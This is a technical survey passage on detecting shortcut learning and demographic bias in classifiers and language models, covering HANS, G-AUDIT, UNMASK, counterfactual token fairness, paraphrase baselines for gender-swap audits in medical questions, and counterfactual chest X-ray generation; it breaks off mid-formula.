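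The test set, HANS, has 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates, choosing nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar words wouldn't explain the errors.

All four models tested did well on ordinary MNLI test pairs, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was among the best at the time. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rules gave the correct answer, but when the rules were wrong, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the models were repeating the same mistake rather than failing at random on new sentences.

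The HANS results show that the models had not learned to use grammar as the task requires, but they are less conclusive about which cue the models used instead. Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so the test can't fully separate overlap from anything else the template sentences have in common. BERT also did not apply the shortcut rules to every pair. It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, but it recognised 49% of the time that a clause after "if" or a similar word might not be true.

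### Small edits that change the correct answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a test that doesn't need a list of suspected cues. Experts slightly edit an existing test example so that its correct label changes. For instance, they might change "The film starts slowly but pays off" to "The film starts slowly and never pays off". The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. One strict score is the number of sets in which the model gets every version right.

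A classifier that relied only on a cue the edit left unchanged, such as the word "slowly", the length of the review or the name of the director, would give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong. Labeling both versions correctly therefore rules out exclusive reliance on any unchanged cue, including cues that nobody thought of. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the classifier may just be unable to handle the phrase "never pays off". Each contrast set also takes expert work to build.

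A counterfactual input changes an attribute that should not matter and keeps the correct label the same, so a change in the output is evidence that the classifier relies on that attribute.

### Test sets balanced across groups of people

The attribute can also be a demographic trait. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that women, men, and people with darker and lighter skin were all well represented. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

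In a follow-up audit published the next year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had improved their programs. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. These figures describe products from 2018 and are weak evidence about current ones. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), the audits' method of reporting results by subgroup has become a standard in machine learning.

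A balanced test set shows that error rates differ between groups, but not which cue is responsible. The programs might have had too few photographs of darker-skinned women to learn from, handled dark skin badly in some lighting, or treated a hairstyle as a sign of gender. Each of these would produce a gap but need a different remedy.

In the earlier hospital example, an audit by age would show the gap in false positive rates but not that the X-ray machine caused it. If the auditor also split the patients by machine, the age gap would disappear. But the auditor can do this only if the hospital recorded which machine took each image.

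People who build a test set can also introduce a gap by accident. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises that the mix of slide scanners should not vary with patients' age. If it did, a classifier that performed badly on images from one scanner would seem to perform badly on one age group. The mix of diagnoses may vary with age, because it does among real patients.

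### Searching the data for possible cues

When nobody knows which cue to test, researchers can search the dataset before training a model. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool, G-AUDIT, to do this. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, and ICT&health reported on it in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

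The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes the kind of problem the team had in mind. A collection of skin images comes from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which use different cameras. Doctors at the cancer clinic often place a ruler beside a growth to track its size. A classifier could learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer and then fail on a photograph from a patient's phone.

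G-AUDIT calculates two quantities for each attribute, utility and detectability. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It is measured as the mutual information H(label) − H(label given attribute), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Half the patients in the earlier X-ray dataset are diseased, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the machine makes the label 90% certain, which leaves 0.47 bits. The machine's utility is therefore 0.53 bits, before Drenkow and colleagues' adjustment for chance and the number of categories.

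Detectability is how much the input reveals about the attribute. The researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute and measure how well its predictions match the true values on held-out examples. This model could guess the X-ray machine by recognising the disease, so they train one model on diseased patients and another on healthy ones. They don't split the examples by label when the input determines the label, as when annotators judge a sentence in a medical record, because the split can then create an association that doesn't otherwise exist.

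An attribute has to score high on both utility and detectability to be a likely shortcut. In a set of 25,331 skin images, the year of collection and the image's original height and width had the highest combined scores. Their utilities were about 0.05 and their detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. The researchers had resized every image, so the original dimensions must have left other traces, perhaps of the camera or the clinic. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was easier to detect, at 0.42, but had no utility.

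To find out how much damage an attribute with a utility of 0.05 could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and trained classifiers on them. The mark was always visible, and they varied how closely it followed the label. They then tested the classifiers on images where the mark pointed to the wrong label. For a mark about as informative as the year of collection, the AUC fell by around 0.2. This is a rough upper limit on the drop a real attribute would cause, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the mark.

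The team also examined passages from medical records that might contain stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A classifier that relied on specialty could still make more errors for some groups than for others, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

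G-AUDIT finds correlations in the data that a classifier could exploit, but it does not show that any particular classifier relies on them. There is some evidence that its measures help predict such reliance. *Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version of the method by inserting artefacts into medical images and training hundreds of models. The screening reliably identified the artefacts that biased the models, even when those artefacts were almost invisible. A real sign of disease also has high utility and detectability, though, so an expert still has to decide which attributes are irrelevant to the task. The tool also can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded, such as the presence of a ruler.

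*SPELUNKA* (2026) could help researchers find unrecorded attributes. It identified "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent elements in the Waterbirds test set from the images alone, without labels for birds or backgrounds. Researchers can then test whether a classifier uses these elements, since their frequency doesn't show that it does.

### Clustering a model's explanations

Examining the trained model is another way to find candidate shortcuts. An attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. A single map might show that a classifier used the background of one photograph, but not whether it does so regularly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which looks for patterns across many maps.

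The method starts with a map for every image in a class, often shrunk to a coarser grid. It then compares every pair of maps and groups the similar ones together. A person examines the groups and decides what each has in common. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with images of the digit zero, half of them red and half white. The maps formed two clear groups, one where the model had relied on the digit's colour and one where it had relied on its shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets by plotting the results in two dimensions for people to inspect.

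SpRAy comes closer to measuring reliance than a dataset audit does, because its attribution maps come from the model's own predictions. But the maps are estimates, and someone has to recognise the cue in them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that SpRAy has no statistical test for the dataset as a whole. They also note that models can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that doctors generally can't identify, so a person looking at the clusters could miss such a cue.

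Achara and colleagues propose an alternative that compares three models: the one under examination, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute. They rank image regions by their importance to each model. If the examined model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than expected from the balanced model's ranking, they treat this as evidence of a shortcut. The method requires labels for the attribute but not a visible cue, and they describe its evidence as correlational.

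Tools of this kind also need testing on data that contains no shortcuts. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods and ran 12 of them on artificial data without any shortcut. Three raised a false alarm every time. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers required at least seven methods to agree. Most of these methods examine a model's internal features, so they can show that the model encodes an attribute without showing that the attribute affects its output.

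### From a correlation to reliance

A classifier relies on an attribute if its output depends on that attribute, and the most direct way to check this is to change the attribute and see whether the output changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combined such a test with an automatic search for cues in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, on MNLI and applied the method to both.

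The search starts with 5,000 training examples. A language model, GPT-4o, receives them in small batches without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It also writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the system removes near-duplicates. On MNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to 172.

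For each pattern and label, the system then tests whether the two occur together more often than chance would explain, correcting for the large number of tests. It measures the strength of the association as an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in one part of the data and again in a separate part. After further filtering, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the highest combined scores for strength, frequency and precision.

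So far, the results describe only the dataset. The system then checks the model on training examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it predicts. For the negation pattern, these are non-contradiction pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. If the model still answers "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without the negation, the pattern passes. This is a version of the cell-by-cell test, and all ten patterns passed it for both models.

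Finally, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and the second language model checks that the label is still correct. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

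| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
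| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. Three of the nine involve word overlap, the cue that HANS targets. Retraining BERT with the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two models because earlier work had established which cues each uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can rediscover known shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

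The cell-by-cell test is not enough on its own. With RoBERTa, four patterns passed it but failed the edit test. Examples that share a pattern probably have other things in common, and RoBERTa may have been responding to those. For three of the four patterns, the average change was under 3 points, but each pattern had only 47 to 78 edited pairs, so the edit test could have missed a small effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, but the result they present as proof is poor evidence. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test in both models. They had only 27 pairs for this pattern, compared with 421 for the negation pattern, yet the edits lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation. By the researchers' own calculation, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting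 an effect of that size.

In two datasets of film reviews, the search found words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5, higher than for most of the confirmed MNLI patterns. The researchers had enough examples to test five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average change was less than 1 point.

This null result shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words like "terrible" when others carry the same meaning, which is how a good sentiment classifier should behave. BERT may still use those words, because an edit that removes one has to keep the review negative and will usually put another negative expression in its place. The result also suggests that editing a text does not, by itself, move the output enough to produce a false confirmation. The experiment used only one training run of one model.

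The results were less clear for toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight groups. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average but only 59.0% in the worst of the 16 cells. The search found ten patterns, and the edits confirmed all ten in both models. Six contained words for religious, racial or other groups, and removing those words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. This is direct evidence of a shortcut that could lead a moderation system to remove harmless comments because they mention a particular group.

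But the largest change, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic, so relying on them is not obviously a fault.

The test's value also depends on the quality of the edits. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else in a sentence fixed. When several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the change in the classifier's output is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. When edits had to remove one pattern and leave the others, one of the ten CivilComments patterns no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

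## What does it show when an edited text changes the output?

Toxic-comment classifiers were an early case in which editing a text exposed a shortcut. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that one such classifier had a high false positive rate on comments containing words like "gay", because those words appeared relatively often in training comments labelled toxic. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a similar classifier with counterfactual inputs. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

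If two sentences differ by one word and a classifier scores them differently, that word must account for the difference. But a single pair, perhaps chosen because it was striking, doesn't show how common such differences are.

### The token fairness gap

Garg and colleagues measured the problem across a whole dataset. They took comments that contained a term for a group, swapped in other such terms, and recorded how far the score moved. For one comment x, the counterfactual token fairness gap is

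gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the edited versions x′,

where f is the classifier's toxicity score, from 0 to 1. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The gap for a dataset is the average over all comments that contain a group term.

The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" changed the score to 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". A sentence's gap is the average absolute difference between its score and the scores of its edited versions. With only these five terms, the gap is 0.78 for the "gay" sentence and 0.42 for the "straight" sentence. With 35 terms and short, non-toxic comments from an internet forum, the average gap was 0.14.

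The formula uses absolute differences, so it measures the size of the changes but not their direction. It also doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that gave every comment a score of 0.5 would have a gap of zero. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can have no gap and still violate equalized odds. If people mention two groups in different kinds of comments, the classifier might be accurate on one kind and poor on the other, even though swapping the terms never changes a score. A classifier can also have equal error rates on real comments and still have a gap, because it can fail on combinations of group and context that the data don't contain.

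### When the two versions should score differently

Some swaps change the correct answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier required to score both alike would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark, and missing insults could harm the group the test is meant to protect.

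The researchers avoided most of these pairs by focusing on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Swapping the group in a harmless comment rarely turns it into an attack, whereas a toxic comment is sometimes toxic only because of the group it names. However, a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the edit changes the phrase to "white power".

Asymmetric pairs were common enough to matter. When Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to give a comment and its swapped version equal scores, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of them, about a third, had an asymmetric counterpart.

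In medicine, a patient's sex or age can be a legitimate reason for a different diagnosis. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore separately evaluates cases in which demographic information is relevant to the answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, kept only cases in which the majority of clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the edit. This removed about 10% to 23% of the cases with an edited gender. Models still became less accurate on the remaining cases. When the researchers rewrote these cases in colourful language, one model's accuracy on whether patients could manage at home fell from 78.5% to 67.1%.

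### Swapped words, templates and rewritten sentences

Swapping words from a list is quick, and anyone can check what changed. But a list covers only the references its author thought of, and a single swap can leave a sentence that makes no sense. For example, if an editor changes "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church", they also have to change "church" to "synagogue".

With templates such as "I am a [adjective] [group]", the researcher controls every word and knows the correct label in advance. But the resulting sentences are short and unlike most real comments, so a classifier might pass the test and still fail on ordinary writing.

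In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) compared four methods for removing references to Islam from 200 real, non-toxic comments while keeping their meaning. One method deleted words on a list, and another replaced them with Christian equivalents. A third used Polyjuice, a program built on the language model GPT-2 to produce varied edits. The fourth gave LaMDA, a much larger language model from Google, instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". Three of the researchers then rated the results.

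| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam left | Met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Substituting words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

An edit met every requirement if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, kept its label and stayed reasonably close to the original meaning. Substitution did best, but partly because Islam was a topic that suited it. On 20 comments about transgender people, substitution succeeded only 35% of the time, about the same as LaMDA's 36% on a larger set. Fryer and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender athletes, so the edited comment still refers to the original topic.

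LaMDA could replace references that were not on any list, but it often changed other things. In a comment asking who was influencing a politician, it replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with the Democrats, the Republicans and the Supreme Court. This removed the reference to Islam and turned a question about foreign influence into one about domestic politics. In another comment, it changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. If a classifier scored the original and edited versions of that comment differently, the cause could be religion, sex or clothing.

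The measured bias also depended on the editing method. Fryer and colleagues ran the successful edits through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after LaMDA's edits and 0.17 after deletion. These averages cover partly different comments, because each method succeeded on different ones. The methods also make different comparisons. Substitution compares Islam with Christianity, while deletion compares a comment about religion with one that may not mention religion at all. If the classifier treats every mention of religion as slightly toxic, as the researchers suspect, substitution will not detect this.

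### Would any edit have changed the answer?

Even when a swap is perfect, the model might have responded in the same way to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 questions from a medical exam, leaving out those where the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. They changed every gendered word to its opposite and recorded the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model gave a different answer. They also measured the flip rate for a baseline edit, a change that should not matter, by paraphrasing one sentence.

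With an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers, or about 137 of the 919. The paraphrase changed 14.1%, or about 130. An auditor who had run only the gender swap might have reported 137 cases of gender bias, but it changed only about seven more answers than the paraphrase did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An editor can't change a patient's gender in a text without changing the words. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes how common the words are and how they fit with the rest of the sentence. The editor could instead add "the patient is female", but the model might respond differently to that version. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment, because the measured effect is the combined effect of several changes. Yang and colleagues use the paraphrase much as a drug trial uses a placebo, to estimate how much of the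 effect comes from changes other than gender.

This comparison only works if the gender swap and the paraphrase change about the same amount of text. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers about whether a patient could manage at home, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens each gender swap changed and used another language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the text by the same amount, allowing up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. In one 58-token case, the swap changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase only changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

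They then compared the two edits question by question. This matters because some questions are close calls that almost any edit can tip, while others have an obvious answer. For each question, they measured how far the gender swap moved the model's answer probabilities and subtracted how far the paraphrase moved them. A one-sided paired t-test checked whether the average difference was above zero. One of their distance measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

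JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M),

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, M is their average, and the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, the divergence is about 0.02, although the answer stays the same and the flip rate doesn't register the change.

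A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so it needs a different test. Yang and colleagues drew 919 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated both rates. They did this 10,000 times. In 27% of these samples, the gender swap's rate was no higher than the paraphrase's, which gives a p-value of 0.27.

The result was different for a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The gender swap flipped 7.4% of its answers (about 68) and the paraphrase flipped 6.0% (about 55), a difference of about 13 answers (p = 0.038). The divergence test also showed an effect. The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but there is some evidence that it responded to gender beyond the effect of rewording.

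### Reanalysing a clinical benchmark

Yang and colleagues next returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style affect language models more than they affect clinicians. The new analysis covered two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions about care and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. Five measures of change for each combination gave 120 tests.

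After correction for multiple testing, five of the 120 tests remained significant. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. The 120 tests were five analyses of each of 24 combinations of model, question and edit, and the significant results came from just two of those combinations.

Even the effect of colourful language may be partly due to the number of tokens changed. The colourful versions often changed more than half of the tokens, and GPT-5.2 could not always produce a paraphrase that changed as many. Half of the paraphrases for this edit came within 3% of their target, but a few fell far short. For the gender edits, 196 of the 200 paraphrases were within the limit, so a mismatch in the number of tokens changed does not explain why those edits showed no effect.

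To check that the method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues asked the models "Is this patient male?" Swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect. This confirms that the test can detect a very large effect, but it provides little evidence about whether the test would catch a small one.

### Flips and direction

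If changing the gender in a text changes a model's answer more often than paraphrasing the text does, this shows that the model is unusually sensitive to gender. A model that doesn't meet this test can still treat women worse, because the flip rate counts changes in both directions. For example, if changing the patient's gender changes the model's decision about treatment in 100 of 1,000 pairs of texts, the flip rate is 10% whether all 100 changes disadvantage women or only half do.

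| Edit | "Yes" to "no" | "No" to "yes" | Flip rate | Change in share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50 | 50 | 10% | None |
| Man to woman, no consistent direction | 50 | 50 | 10% | None |
| Man to woman, mostly one direction | 80 | 20 | 10% | −6 points |

All three edits have the same flip rate, but only the last one reduces treatment for women on average. McNemar's test can detect this difference. It ignores the 900 pairs in which nothing changed and checks whether the 100 flips divide evenly, as coin tosses would. By chance, a split at least as uneven as 80 to 20 would happen about once in a billion tries, and one at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time.

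Even if the changes split evenly between the two directions, a model that changes one answer in ten when a patient's gender is edited is still at fault, because many patients are getting advice that depends on something irrelevant. But the same is true of patients whose doctors phrase their notes differently, and the remedy is a more stable model. An average of zero can also hide opposite effects. For example, women might lose treatment for heart disease and gain it for migraine, and the two changes would cancel out in the average.

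Yang and colleagues found that swapping the gender in a person's biography shifted models' answers about that person's profession in a clear direction. They used 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models to name the person's profession. They compared each gender-swapped biography with a paraphrase of the original and used regression to estimate the average shift towards "professor" or "nurse".

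Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to the probability of "nurse". If a model gave each occupation a 50% probability, a drop of 0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" to 38%. The p-value was far below one in a billion.

However, very few answers changed. In the larger model, the gender swap changed 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies. For most people, the models gave one profession a probability close to 1. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. The bias would matter little in a system that only sorted people into two professions, but it could matter more if an employer used the scores to rank candidates with similar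 qualifications.

Another of their results, from DiscrimEval, is harder to interpret. DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger Llama model, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but Yang and colleagues used only measures that ignore direction for this benchmark. If paraphrasing raises the log-odds in some cases and lowers them in others, while changing the race mostly raises them, the two edits could look equally large on those measures and still have very different consequences.

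### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is to run the same text again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) measured this in an AI agent that worked through medical cases in steps, from assessing urgency to prescribing drugs. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything. The agent's actions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons between runs (8.7%).

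The rate depended heavily on the decision. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no written criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor therefore can't use another model's baseline or apply one figure to every decision.

A study without a baseline is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a phrase giving the patient's age, race and sex to medical exam questions, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. They had run each original question ten times but did not report how often those runs disagreed. Some of the added phrases also contradicted the case, including one that introduced a 45-year-old white man just before the description of a 25-year-old woman. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that their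 results do not isolate the effects of race or sex, so the 20.3% is better read as a measure of general instability.

Comparing an edit with repeated runs of the same text accounts for randomness, but not for sensitivity to wording. In the MedPerturb analysis, 14 of the 24 combinations changed the answers more than repetition did, but only two of those also changed them more than the paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues also tried a baseline that added a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the text. Style changes appeared to have a much larger effect against this baseline, probably because they altered far more of the text than the added sentence did. The gender edits still had no significant effect.

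A paraphrase can change a text's meaning. In a medical text, for example, even a small change of wording can make a patient seem more or less reliable. Such a paraphrase will change answers for good reasons, so changing the attribute will have to change even more answers to count as evidence of bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that a language model may also introduce its own biases when it paraphrases. The study reworded only the instructions in its prompts and left the test questions unchanged.

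When the edit changes a name, a natural baseline is to swap in another name from the same group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used this swap as a placebo in tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. Any difference between two sets of names from the same group is a false alarm, so the placebo shows how often the audit produces false alarms. The study also planted artificial differences in treatment to check that the audit could find them. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction.

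### Why a null result does not prove fairness

Flip rates are poor at detecting small but important differences. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller with probability p when a text describes a man and q when it describes a woman. If an auditor runs each version once, the chance that the answers differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate between men and women equals the average of the rates at which two runs on the same text give different answers for each group, plus (q − p)², where p and q are the probabilities of a given answer for men and women. If p is 30% and q is 40%, repeated runs differ 42% of the time for men and 48% for women, which averages 45%. The flip rate between men and women is 46%, so the ten-point difference in treatment adds only one point.

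The result can be even more misleading if the auditor measures the baseline only for men. With probabilities of 70% for men and 80% for women, the flip rate is 38% and the model's self-disagreement rate for men is 42%, so the flip rate is below the baseline even though the model treats men and women differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring self-disagreement for both versions and using McNemar's test to check whether the flips consistently favor one group.

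Small samples make the problem worse. In the exam experiment with the smaller DeepSeek model, the p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points, so the gender swap's flip rate could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below the paraphrase's to about 3 points above it. If answers varied by a similar amount in the MedPerturb analysis, which used only 100 texts and corrected for 12 tests, the excess would have to be about 13 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on the model's answer probabilities were far more sensitive than flip rates, but some companies don't provide those probabilities.

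An equivalence test can give positive evidence that a difference is small. The researcher decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used this approach to audit 17 language models, some in several versions or settings. They described the same patients as men or women of four races, either by stating race and sex or by giving a name, and compared the models' responses to each description with their responses when the patient was a white man.

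Yang and colleagues took many of their cases from Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain that had earlier yielded evidence of racial bias in GPT-2. When they repeated that experiment, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but so were 18 of 28 comparisons between a text and its paraphrase. This shows that GPT-2 was sensitive to wording, but not whether race had an additional effect. A direct test of GPT-2 and two newer models found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients compared with the paraphrase baseline, though with only 50 cases it could have missed a modest one.

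None of the 1,386 comparisons by Young and Matthews remained significant after correction across the whole study. The equivalence tests were more informative, showing that 237 of 238 differences in the Q-Pain cases were smaller than a quarter of a point on a pain scale from 0 to 10. This is good evidence that these models rated pain almost identically for every group, at least with the single prompt format the researchers used.

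The evidence on opioids was weaker. Only 170 of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were demonstrably smaller than five percentage points, and across all the comparisons the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 16 points. When they corrected for multiple tests within each model instead of across the study, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. One version of DeepSeek offered opioids to Black men about 10 points more often than to white men. This is the opposite of the undertreatment of Black patients that studies of human doctors have found.

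A test can also miss bias because its design prevents bias from appearing. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the text. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so their ratings did not change with the patient's race or sex. The researchers removed the patient's rating before the main study.

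## How are counterfactual images made, and can they be trusted?

No single part of a chest X-ray holds the patient's age or the direction of the beam, so a program can't change either one the way an editor changes "he" to "she" in a sentence. In a PA (posterior-anterior) X-ray, the beam passes from back to front, usually through a standing patient. In an AP (anterior-posterior) X-ray, it passes from front to back, which suits patients who can't stand. The heart looks larger in an AP image, and the shoulder blades tend to overlap the lungs. To change the view, a program has to redraw almost the whole image and estimate how the same patient would have looked from the other direction.

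### Infer, set, regenerate

Researchers often base such edits on a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its direct causes. Each equation has the form

variable = f(direct causes, u),

where u stands for everything else that affects the variable. For a chest X-ray, the direct causes might be the view, the patient's age and sex, and whether the patient has an effusion (fluid around the lungs). The term u then covers the shape of the ribs, the patient's posture and anything else particular to that image.

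Suppose that only an image's average brightness mattered, and that brightness = 100 + 20 × portable + u, where "portable" is 1 for the portable machine and 0 for the fixed one. An image from the portable machine has a brightness of 127. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method takes three steps to work out what the fixed machine would have produced:

1. Infer what is particular to this image (abduction). Here u = 127 − 100 − 20 = 7.
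2. Set the attribute to its new value (action). "Portable" becomes 0.
3. Regenerate the image with the same u (prediction). The brightness is 100 + 0 + 7 = 107.

An average image from the fixed machine would have a brightness of 100. The counterfactual keeps the extra 7 because it describes the same patient.

For a whole image, a generative model (a network that produces images) replaces the equation. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) writes the edited image as f(f⁻¹(x, a), a′), where f is the generator, x the original image, a its recorded attributes and a′ the changed ones. Running the generator backwards recovers u, and running it forwards with the changed attributes produces the edited image.

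Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator called RadCF that works this way. An encoder first compresses the X-ray into a shorter code, z₀. During training, the researchers mix this code with random noise z₁ in varying proportions,

z = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁,

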